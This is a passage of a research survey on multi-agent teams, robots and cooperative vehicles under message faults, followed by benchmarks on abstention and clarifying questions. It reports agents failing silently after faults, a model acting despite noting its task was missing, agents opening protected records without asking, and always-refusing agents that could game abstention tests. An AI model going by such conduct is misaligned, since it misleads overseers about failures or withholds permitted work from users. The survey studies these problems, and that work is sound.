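
Detection records were complete for 8,335 failures, and 20.7% of these were silent. In this study, a failure is silent if the team carries on after the fault without rejecting the message or stopping, and later fails. This definition is broader than an agent reporting success after failing, because a team might carry on and still report at the end that it failed.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
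|---|---|
| Evidence arrived with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrived with its meaning changed | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived instead | 10.0% |
| The request never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence was lost or missed its deadline | 0% |

As with tools, agents notice a missing message far more often than a readable but incomplete one. Incomplete evidence accounted for 69.6% of the silent failures.

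The study's strict grading contributes to the 76.2%. For many tasks, the checker requires both a correct answer and the evidence behind it. In one run on a simulated Reddit site, a fault removed three required pieces of evidence and the verifier accepted the message anyway. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure. A company that must audit its agents' decisions would probably agree with that grade, while a user who only wanted the answer would call the run a success.

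Grading also affects which fault looks worst. In the flat team, changing the meaning of the evidence made 99.6% of shopping tasks fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Removing parts of the evidence made 53.0% of shopping tasks and every software repair fail. The researchers explain that the repair tasks require explicit evidence for the final decision, while in shopping the purchase itself may succeed before the fault damages the evidence for it. A ranking of message faults by severity therefore applies only to the kind of task and checker used in the test.

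### A second route to the evidence

Under faults, the flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Nearly all of this difference is explained by the flat team's extra link, which sends a copy of the evidence directly to the deciding agent, so the evidence still arrives if the copy sent to the verifier is lost.

The flat team's lead was about 66 percentage points when the handover was lost and about 42 when a fault changed the evidence, but less than one point for faults in requests or observations. Those faults come earlier, and if the request never reaches the worker, the worker has no evidence to send by either route.

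The headline figures therefore depend heavily on the choice of faults. Five of the six faults occurred at the handover, and the flat team's extra link carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault was applied. A test made up mostly of lost requests would have shown almost no difference between the three teams. The experiment is good evidence that an unimpaired second route helps, but the gap between 53% and 3% is not a general measure of how much better flat teams are.

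A team can also recover from a lost observation by making another one. In tasks that involved administering a shop's website, a worker often read several tables in a row, so it had further chances after losing an observation. In 110 runs with one of the models, the sequential and hierarchical teams lost an observation partway through. The worker later received another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs in which it did not receive another table all failed. When the same fault affected the handover, the worker had already finished reading, no agent fetched the evidence again, and all 110 runs failed.

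One would expect a near-total loss from a chain of agents that never resends anything. Automatic retries can make an agent with failing tools look almost perfect, but these teams did not automatically retry their own messages.

### Changing the team or changing the model

In 1,408 matched cases with faults, switching the team to the flat structure rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures. Giving the team a different model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%, and most of these were failures that the flat structure did not rescue.

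No model can use evidence that never arrives, and after a lost handover these teams had no further step in which to ask for it. But the choice of model still mattered in the flat team, where some evidence usually did arrive. The loss there ranged from 36.8% with the best model to 61.6% with the worst. The study also tested only DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, which leaves out the strongest models available. A strong model allowed to ask a colleague to repeat a message might recover many of the losses that the study attributes to structure.

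The second route barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of the sequential team's runs and 16.6% of the flat team's. Because the flat team had far fewer failures, silent ones made up 51.6% of its total, compared with 18.6% for the sequential team. An operator who adds a backup link can therefore expect fewer failures, but about as many that give no warning.

### Two protections and their limits

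The researchers then tested two protections in 1,098 further runs. One resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't. Resending fixed 67.9% of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, and checking fixed the remaining 32.1%, with no overlap.

| Fault | Success without protection | Success with the protection that helped |
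|---|---|---|
| Lost or duplicated message | 0% | 100% (resending and discarding duplicates) |
| Evidence with parts missing | 55.6% | 100% (checking and fetching again) |
| Evidence about the wrong item | 50.0% | 100% (checking and fetching again) |

The perfect scores come from a narrow set of tasks. On the simulated Reddit site, checking raised the team's success rate with incomplete evidence from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without any fault.

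Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy arrives undamaged. In one experiment with 18 runs per condition and both protections in place, the sequential team succeeded in every run when the fault hit only the first handover, but in none when it also hit the replacement. The flat team still succeeded in every run then, because it had a second link. When the fault hit every route, both teams failed every run. Resending a corrupted copy only repeats the error. A tester should therefore include at least one fault that also affects the backup, as a regional outage would.

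Checking first and fetching only when necessary also saved two web requests per fault-free run, or about one in seven, compared with always fetching twice, with no loss of success.

### Robots that need to hear where to go

Bansal and Gangwani tested simulated robots instead of language models. Their AgentComm-Bench puts four robots on a 20-by-20 grid and gives them three kinds of task. In navigation, a coordinator tells each robot which waypoints to visit. In search, the coordinator sends the robots to different zones to look for hidden targets. In perception, the robots combine what they see into one list of objects. The six impairments are delay, packet loss, reduced bandwidth, unsynchronized clocks, outdated information, and conflicting sensor readings. The benchmark tests each impairment at 11 levels of severity, with 30 runs per level.

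Navigation suffered most. The robots reached 96.7% of their waypoints over a perfect link and the following shares at the highest severities:

| Impairment at its highest setting | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|
| Delay of 500 milliseconds | 65.8% |
| Clocks up to 10 steps apart | 52.2% |
| 80% of messages lost | 10.0% |
| No bandwidth left | 3.6% |
| Information not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% |
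| For comparison, robots that never communicate | 3.6% |

Sending every message twice raised the result from 10.0% to 21.9% at 80% independent loss, where duplication reduces the effective loss to 64%. The result rose from 55.0% to 86.1% at 40% loss. On a bursty link with the same average loss, it rose only from 58.3% to 68.3%, because both copies often fell into the same burst.

The fall to 10.0% probably has more to do with these robots than with robot teams in general. The coordinator repeats each robot's current target at each of the 50 steps. Even at 80% loss, about ten of those messages arrive, and a robot that remembered its target would need only one for each of its three waypoints. The low score suggests that the robots mostly wander when a message is missing. Bansal and Gangwani say the method that sends duplicates also keeps the last state it received, but robots that kept walking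 towards a remembered target would probably score higher than 21.9%. Remembering the target might help far more than sending a second copy of each message.

Another of their comparisons has a similar weakness. When they sent duplicates without extra bandwidth, each copy had to be half as long, and success fell to 34.2% even on a perfect link. They conclude that complete messages matter more than duplicates when bandwidth is scarce. But each message was a list of 400 numbers, one for every cell, with a single 1 marking the target, so the shortened list left out half the grid. Nine bits can identify one of 400 cells, but the full list used 12,800. With a more compact format, the robots could have sent hundreds of copies within the same budget.

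Messages matter less when a robot already knows its own goal. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested four robots that exchange messages to avoid colliding, and reports that performance declined smoothly as more messages dropped out. Severe problems appeared only at extreme dropout rates. In a run with 95% dropout, only one robot finished the task.

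### Was shared perception immune to packet loss?

In the perception task, packet loss, delay, reduced bandwidth and unsynchronized clocks had no effect at any severity. Bansal and Gangwani say this kind of shared perception is immune to packet loss because of how the robots combine their reports. For each cell, the robots keep the highest value that any of them reports, so a missing report doesn't change what the others have seen.

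However, robots that never communicated scored 95.8 out of 100 on this task, the same as robots with a perfect link. Each robot could reliably see its own quarter of the grid. Losing every message would therefore not lower the score, however the robots combined their reports, so the task could not reveal harm from packet loss. Bansal and Gangwani acknowledge that the task doesn't test whether communication is necessary, but the claim of immunity needs testing on a task that requires communication.

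In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-lane highway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, half of which sent their sensor detections to the others ten times a second. In more than 1,000 runs, a car using its own sensors alone located only about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres, because other vehicles blocked its view of the rest. With perfect shared data, it located about 98%, even at long range.

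Packet loss then made almost no difference at short and medium distances and reduced performance by about 8% at 500 metres. On average, 3.4 vehicles reported the same object, and 2.8 of those reports arrived. This is much better evidence that shared perception can tolerate packet loss, because here the messages were providing a real benefit. As in the flat team's success, the same fact could arrive by several independent routes. An emptier road, where perhaps only one other vehicle could see the object, would not have that protection.

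Wrong messages can make agents perceive objects that don't exist. In the grid world, outdated or conflicting reports reduced the perception score from 95.8 to 14.0, because the rule of keeping the highest value filled the map with false objects. On the simulated highway, noisy sensors reduced the share of vehicles located with shared data from 98% to about 75%. They also created an average of four ghost vehicles in each 50-metre band of distance, because the car failed to recognise that several inaccurate reports referred to the same vehicle. The share of real vehicles located was still higher than for a car on its own, but that measure doesn't count ghosts, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

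### A commander or an auction

How a team divides its work also affects how much it depends on messages. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, had four simulated defenders protect a region against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made each side's decisions once per second. They compared three kinds of team:

- **Commander:** One defender's model assigns a task to everyone.
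- **Auction:** Each defender calculates a bid for every task, and the defenders exchange bids until they agree on who does what.
- **Independent:** Each defender takes the task with its own highest bid. Defenders still tell one another where they have seen intruders.

Each team played 60 games under each of five network conditions. One condition was an attack, in which a defender sent false reports. Across the other four conditions, intruders got through in 15% of games against the auction team, 29% against the independent team and 32% against the commander.

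The bursty link used the Gilbert-Elliott model with $p = 0.15$ and $r = 0.30$. It lost 90% of messages in the bad state and none in the good state, which gives an average loss of 30%. The researchers compared this with independent loss at the same rate, and with a short radio range that forced defenders to relay messages. Independent loss changed no team's result by more than 2 points. The table shows the effect of the other two conditions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

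| Change in games lost, percentage points | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty loss | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
| Short radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

All three intervals for bursty loss include zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that bursts hurt any of the teams. The bursts were also very short. Defenders exchanged messages every 0.1 seconds, so an average bad period lasted a third of a second, while the models decided only once per second. The chance that a link loses ten messages in a row, and is thus silent for a whole second, is

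$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 \times (0.7 \times 0.9)^9 \approx 0.5\%$$

A tester who wants to know whether a commander can cope with bursts would need bursts that last for several decisions.

The evidence on short radio range is stronger. The commander's losses rose by 18 points, 20 more than the auction team's (interval 2 to 38). Only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. The auction team's network was worse, with all active defenders connected only 14% of the time, compared with 61% for the commander's team. But a defender that loses contact in an auction team can still act on its own bids, whereas one waiting for orders continues its old task. The drawback was that two or more defenders in the auction team chose the same task in 27% of checks, up from none on a perfect network.

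The commander also did worse for reasons unrelated to the network. It lost 15 of 60 games even with perfect communication, and it almost never sent anyone to scout for intruders. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, lost 8 of 60 as commander, although that difference could be due to chance. Ullah and colleagues didn't test the stronger commander with a short radio range or bursty loss, so it might cope better with those conditions than the table suggests.

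An auction does not guarantee good results either. When the cheaper model could freely change the bidding formula, the auction team's losses rose from 15% to 53%. The simulation also paused while the models were thinking and gave every defender its teammates' exact positions, even when they were out of radio contact. Both simplifications make coordination easier than it would be for real drones.

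Some teams need very few messages to divide their work. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) points out that robots have nothing to negotiate if only one of them can do each task. In its baseline condition, robots completed 95.4% of tasks while sending about 1% of the data needed to share everything they knew. When messages could get lost, the researchers found a workable setting that used about 10% of that data, because the robots had to repeat information to make up for losses. A setting that sends less data may also work, but the comparison suggests that a protocol tuned for a perfect link can send too little data over an unreliable one.

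### Vehicles that share what they see

A car can also receive sensor data from other cars and from roadside units. These usually send features, the intermediate results that a neural network calculates from a laser scan. Most studies assume that features arrive without delay. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured transmission over real radios. They drove three cars past a roadside unit in 24 scenes at intersections, motorway ramps and car parks, then calculated how long each of six methods would take to deliver its data.

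Each method's score is its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections. The table shows the scores when a car receives data from all three partners and a detection counts as correct if it overlaps the real vehicle by at least half.

| Method | Data per frame, megabytes | Delivery time, seconds | Score with an unlimited link | Score with the real link |
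|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30.0 | 107 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 | 12.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| V2VAM | 1.3 | 11.3 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

CoSDH scores highest of all over the real link because it sends the least data, but a laboratory that tested only with an unlimited link would have ranked it last.

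Adding partners could even lower performance. With an unlimited link, V2VNet's score rose from 0.42 with only the roadside unit to 0.75 with all three partners, but with the real link it fell from 0.33 to 0.23. Every additional partner used the same radio channel and delayed everyone's data.

Cars on their own scored between 0.18 and 0.24, so five of the six methods seem to have been well worth using despite their delays. Part of this apparent benefit may come from a difference in detectors, because the lone cars used older ones. In another CooperScene experiment, a lone car with a newer detector scored 0.38 when judged in three dimensions and 0.56 when judged from above. The data don't show how much sharing would help if the detector were the same in both cases.

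### Why a smaller message can be worth more

*Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) examines which parts of a message need to arrive on time, using CoSDH and the delivery time that Wu and colleagues measured. The cars record ten frames a second, so a delay of 893 milliseconds makes the data about eight frames old. This delay reduced a strict detection score from 23.78 to 16.99 out of 100. In one case, a vehicle moved 5.6 metres during the delay, and the receiving car missed it at its new position and falsely detected a vehicle at the old one.

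On a separate set of scenes, a delay of a single frame already caused about half of the total loss. Making a slow link slightly faster would therefore recover little. The researchers instead left the full messages late and added a small extra stream that arrived within the frame it described. It contained about 6% of the data, and they compared three ways of choosing which parts to include:

- Parts in which the sender was most confident that it saw an object recovered less than 5% of the loss.
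- Random parts recovered about 8%.
- Parts that differed most from what the receiver already had recovered about 80%.

Choosing what to send by confidence did worse than choosing at random because parked cars are easy to detect with confidence, but the receiver's old data already shows them in the right place. Sending more data could also lower the score. In a smaller test, a stream with 11.3% of the data arrived one frame late and scored 5.4 points lower than one with 6.1%.

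A sender that transmits only changes has to know exactly what data the receiver has. Yang and colleagues had the sender keep a copy of the receiver's data, and the copy matched in all 95,446 cases they checked. However, their test replayed recorded scenes with a fixed delay for each setting, so the sender always knew when a message would arrive. On a link that loses messages unpredictably, the copy would diverge from the receiver's data unless the receiver confirmed what it had received. Extending the test to include lost confirmations would show how much of the 80% remains.

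### What delay does to the driving

A lower detection score matters only if it changes what the car does. In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of sharing data from roadside units with a simulated self-driving car. They delayed the data by 0.5 to 1 second and calculated a driving score that combines route progress with penalties for collisions and other violations. A car without shared data scored 69.1.

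| Method | Score without delay | Score with delay |
|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 | 65.1 |
| Sharing final detections | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| Sharing raw sensor data | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 | 71.2 |

V2X-ViT was the best method without delay, but with delay it was the only one that did worse than the lone car. It collided on 5 of 19 routes (26.3%) without delay and 8 (42.1%) with delay, while the lone car collided on 7 (36.8%). The delayed system and the lone car differ by only one route, which is very weak evidence that delay made sharing worse than not sharing.

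Small errors in the reported positions affected different methods than delay did. With errors of up to 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees, sharing raw data scored 64.2 and F-Cooper 62.5, both below the lone car, while V2X-ViT scored 77.2. A method can therefore work well with inaccurate positions but poorly with delay, and testing only one impairment could lead to choosing the wrong method.

### When communication makes a team more fragile

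Whether to connect robots at all depends on how the impaired team's actual score compares with the score of robots working alone.

Even when messages are lost, communicating is rarely worse than not communicating at all. In AgentComm-Bench, navigating robots that lost 80% of their messages reached 10.0% of their waypoints, compared with 3.6% for robots that never communicated. The simulated highway cars also located more vehicles with lossy sharing than with no sharing. When a message is lost, the robot usually just misses the benefit of that message and still has the information it had before.

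The exception is a team that divides its work so that no agent can finish alone. If the agent making the decision has no evidence of its own and no way to ask for it, one lost handover makes the task fail. A single agent doing all the work would have no handover to lose. *When Messages Go Wrong* didn't test one, so its results can't establish whether a single agent would have beaten the sequential team's 3.3%, though even a low score would have been enough. The independent defenders in the perimeter simulation don't provide this comparison either, because they still shared their sightings.

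Late or incorrect messages are more dangerous, because the receiver may replace its own good information with bad information from the sender. The clearest case is the grid-world perception task, where robots scored 95.8 alone and 14.0 with outdated reports. These robots had nothing to gain from communicating and accepted whatever they received.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how often the link is bad. Suppose that sharing raises a score by $G$ when the link works and lowers it by $H$ when it doesn't, both relative to working alone. If the link is bad for a fraction $q$ of the time, sharing pays on average when

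$$q < \frac{G}{G + H}$$

For V2X-ViT, $G$ is 81.0 − 69.1 = 11.9 and $H$ is 69.1 − 65.1 = 4.0, so sharing would be worthwhile unless the delays were present more than about 75% of the time. That figure is very rough because there were only 19 routes. For the grid-world perception task, $G$ is 0, so sharing is never worthwhile.

A receiver can reduce $H$ by checking the age of each message and ignoring those that are too old. This works for delayed messages if the clocks agree, but it doesn't catch a recent message that contains a wrong position. The team must also be able to work without the discarded messages. The simulated robots in *Resilient Decentralized Ergodic Coverage for Scalable Multi-Robot Systems in Unknown Time-Varying Environments* (2026) could work without messages with little loss of speed. Six robots took about 228 steps to cover an area without any communication and 201 with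 all of them connected. After four dropped out, the remaining two took about 330 steps with or without communication.

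## Experiments that withhold or blur information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. In its introductory example, a dog's owner asks a chatbot how much prednisone to give and says the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The question contains nothing false, but nobody can answer it without knowing the weight.

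Testers create information gaps by removing a fact from a request, hiding part of a simulated world, or degrading the output of a sensor such as a camera. They then have to work out whether a good agent would act anyway, ask, search further or abstain.

### Missing facts and hard questions

A question is unanswerable if two situations fit everything the agent can find out but require different answers. For example, an agent can't determine the right drug dose for a dog if it has no way to learn the dog's weight, because a 10-kilogram dog needs 50 milligrams and a 20-kilogram dog needs 100. A better model or more computation can't recover the weight, though either may succeed on a hard question, which contains everything needed to answer it.

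Extra reasoning can make models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Letting a reasoning model reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are probably out of date. Consistent with these findings, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning made models better at abstaining.

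A model's uncertainty about its answer is also a poor guide to whether the question can be answered. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that in five small open models, separating answerable from unanswerable questions required a different signal from separating right answers from wrong ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has no separate category for questions that are answerable but too hard for the model. Testers need to distinguish these from unanswerable questions because a stronger model may be able to answer them, while only more information can make an unanswerable question answerable.

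### Checking that the fact is really gone

Deleting a sentence doesn't always make a task unanswerable. For their mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues chose problems that give some background before the final question, then deleted all the background. This method is simple, but a model that saw a well-known problem in training might remember the deleted part.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) states each problem formally, as a set of variables and rules. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the number left is $y = x_0 - 1$, but the problem doesn't give $x_0$. Because the problem is formal, a program can prove that $y$ is unknown and that learning $x_0$ would be enough to find it, so the right question to ask is known in advance.

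Experimenters can also withhold the right answer from a multiple-choice test. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each of 194 science questions twice, first with the right answer among the options and then with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions include an option to abstain, which is correct only in the second.

Open-ended work has no such formula, so Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, test by experiment whether a missing detail is essential. They delete one or two details from a task and run agents on it several times. If some runs succeed, the agents could at least sometimes infer what was missing. If every run fails and the runs end in different states, the detail was probably essential. If every run fails but all end in the same state, the deletion may have created a different but valid task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".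 Of 233 altered office tasks, 146 lacked an essential detail, 69 were at least sometimes solvable, and 18 had become new tasks.

Repeated failure is weaker evidence than a proof. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 51% chance of failing three runs in a row. A stronger agent might also find the deleted detail in a file that weaker agents never opened.

### Removing facts from an agent's instructions

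*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and added six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context (for example, which data source to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version, including the complete one, three times with each of four kinds of agent software, for a total of 20,160 runs. The checker graded every run against the requirements of the complete task.

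| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

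The 12.5% success rate for tasks with a missing goal understates how well the agents behaved. Nobody answered their questions, so an agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted usually counted as a failure. To estimate the effect of an answer, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised success to 36.6%, less than half of the 76.5% for complete tasks. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that asking once is enough to get every missing detail.

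The 0% for missing constraints mostly reflects the test's design, because the checker enforced rules the agents had never seen, such as a ban on opening certain records. A careful agent could have asked before opening protected data, but agents rarely asked when constraints were unclear.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best on complete tasks, but their average scores on the incomplete ones ranked fourth and fifth of the five models. Crediting the models for their questions did not change this order. A ranking based on complete instructions may therefore be a poor guide to which model handles vague ones best.

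Ambiguity did much less damage in *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which altered users' messages and tool replies in existing benchmarks but kept every task solvable. The right response was therefore always to finish the task, after asking or searching further if necessary. Across 24 models, these changes reduced success by an average of 20.8%. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 72% with altered user messages and to 61% with altered tool replies. Ambiguous instructions did less harm than contradictory ones, and incomplete tool replies less than tools that failed outright.

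One likely reason for the difference from AM-Bench is that τ²-bench has a simulated user who replies. The sizes of the drops don't apply to everyday use, because a language model wrote the alterations following instructions that the researchers had tuned to hurt the performance of OpenAI's o3 model as much as possible.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a more extreme test, which replaces the entire task description with "xxxx" while an agent is working in a simulated world. The model can respond with an action or a question. GPT-5.6 Sol returned an ordinary action in 81.3% of responses in a household world, 36.7% in a science laboratory and 94.6% in an online shop. Acting may sometimes be reasonable, because the agent's earlier actions can hint at the goal, but in some responses the model acknowledged that the task was missing and acted anyway.

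### Hiding part of a simulated world

In a simulated world, the tester knows the full state and can choose how much of it the agent sees. One part of QuestBench uses puzzles about stacking blocks and hides part of the starting position. One more observation would determine the shortest solution, and the model must pick it from a list of about 46. Random guessing would be right roughly 3% of the time. Models from 2024 were right 40% to 50% of the time, and could fail even on puzzles they were able to solve when nothing was hidden. They also tended not to choose "not sure" when it was available.

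Newer models have the same difficulty in more realistic settings. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and records that are incomplete or out of date. A simulated operator has the remaining information, for example that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 today instead of 11:40. The agent can question the operator before submitting its first plan. The result is scored by a solver, a program that finds optimal plans. An optimal plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1.

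| Model | Questions per task | Loss when told every fact | Loss of first plan when it had to ask | Loss of final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had the facts, but when it had to ask for them, 58% of its first plans were unworkable. Each task was run only once, so the 58% is uncertain by about 15 points either way, but the gap between the two conditions is too large to be due to chance.

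The operator had rejected up to two earlier plans before each final one. An agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, so it can improve its plan without asking good questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. A tester who wants to measure how well an agent asks questions should therefore score the first plan.

The test is harder than an ordinary conversation because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. Asking "Are there any other constraints?" reveals nothing. Tang and colleagues included this rule because otherwise one general question could reveal every hidden fact. But a human dispatcher would probably answer "Is anything unusual today?", so an agent that relies on such questions might do better in real work than in this test.

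Simulated operators can also be too helpful. When 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary language model. The researchers adjusted their simulated operator to match the people, and it left out the fact in 48% of its replies.

In a simulated emergency, an agent can often go and look for missing information instead of asking for it. *HyPOLE* (2026) describes a wildfire simulation with a firefighting drone and a medical drone, each of which can see only objects within a fixed range. Testers could vary that range to control how much information is withheld. *FireGround* (2026) simulates house fires that keep spreading while an agent takes time to observe. Its results suggest that models struggle to balance gathering information with acting in time.

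Scores in these worlds should again be compared with the best score possible with the same limited view. They are harder to interpret in games against an opponent. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models play a strategy game in which each is partly hidden from the other, so a model may lose because its opponent played well rather than because it handled the hidden information badly.

### Whether the questions are useful

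Counting questions doesn't show whether they were worth asking. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate the value of each hidden fact $h$:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\text{ without } h),\ \ell(x;\text{ with } h)\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of plan $x$. The formula gives the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether $h$ is true, and $\Delta_h$ is that plan's largest possible loss. If $\Delta_h$ is 0, the same plan is best whether or not $h$ is true, so asking about $h$ can't improve the decision.

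A fact can affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In one task, a factory blends ingredients into candy. The day's true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so learning it has a value of 0. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and learning it has a value of 0.093.

Many of the useful facts have a similar counterpart with no value. For example, the return time of vehicle 1 changes the best plan, but that of vehicle 2 doesn't. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds equally often. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the counterparts before making their first plans. On a set of 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the useful facts.

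Agents that operate a computer for simulated users also often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), users tended to leave out requirements when they asked for information. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of those cases, at 23.0% and 11.8%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. When agents did ask about an omitted requirement in an information task, they then met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

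Instructing models to ask for clarification may not make them do it well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted this way either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. They measured a question's usefulness by how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed reference model assigned to the right answer.

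Pu and colleagues divide the improvement in an agent's score by the number of questions it asked. In 300 runs, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was very busy. Sonnet asked 266 questions when the user was available and 124 when the user was busy, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 and 16.7 points respectively. The 142 extra questions therefore added 8.9 points, or 0.06 points each, compared with an average of 0.13 for the busy user, so Sonnet seems to have dropped its less useful questions first.

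### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask a question when the expected penalty it would avoid is greater than the penalty for asking. If its best guess is wrong 30% of the time and the penalty for an error is 10, guessing carries an average penalty of 3. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent gains 2 on average by asking when the penalty for asking is 1, but it should guess when that penalty is 4.

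Answers can be wrong too. If $e$ is the chance that the guess is wrong, $\varepsilon$ the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

$$(e - \varepsilon)L > c$$

A 5% chance of a wrong answer lowers the value of the question in the example from 3 to 2.5. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a version of this rule in which the penalty for an error is 1.

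The same reasoning applies to gathering information before acting. Suppose a rescue drone estimates a 70% chance that a victim is in the left room and a 30% chance that the victim is in the right room. Searching the wrong room first wastes a minute, so going straight to the left room wastes 18 seconds on average. A scan that shows which room the victim is in is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than 18 seconds.

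The general form of the rule also covers questions that only narrow down the possibilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define the value of a question $q$ as

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $V(b)$ is the expected result of the best action given the agent's present belief $b$, $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, and $b_y$ is the belief after hearing it. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and acts when no question is worth its cost. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to decision theorists of the 1950s and 1960s.

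Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these probabilities themselves in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the competing confidence thresholds for each task.

Their method looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue facts that matter in combination. For example, one of Tang and colleagues' transport tasks limits each ride to 25 minutes. Knowing this limit has a value of 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts.

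The downside of asking can also change from moment to moment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. When the agent searches on its own for one task, the person is free to help with the others. But if the agent has other work to do while it waits for an answer, asking straight away becomes a better option.

### Do these tests reward excessive caution?

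If every task in a test is incomplete, an agent that always refuses gets a perfect score. Such an agent would be useless, and developers who trained for a high score could end up with something close to it.

To keep agents from scoring well by always refusing, experimenters usually pair each incomplete task with a complete version and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 such pairs for *AgentAbstain*. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the simulated world. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. An agent that abstains at random with probability $p$ passes both tasks with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

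The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. Some pairs involve contradictory instructions or broken tools rather than missing information. On pairs where the request lacked a necessary detail, scores ranged from 34.2% to 69.4%.

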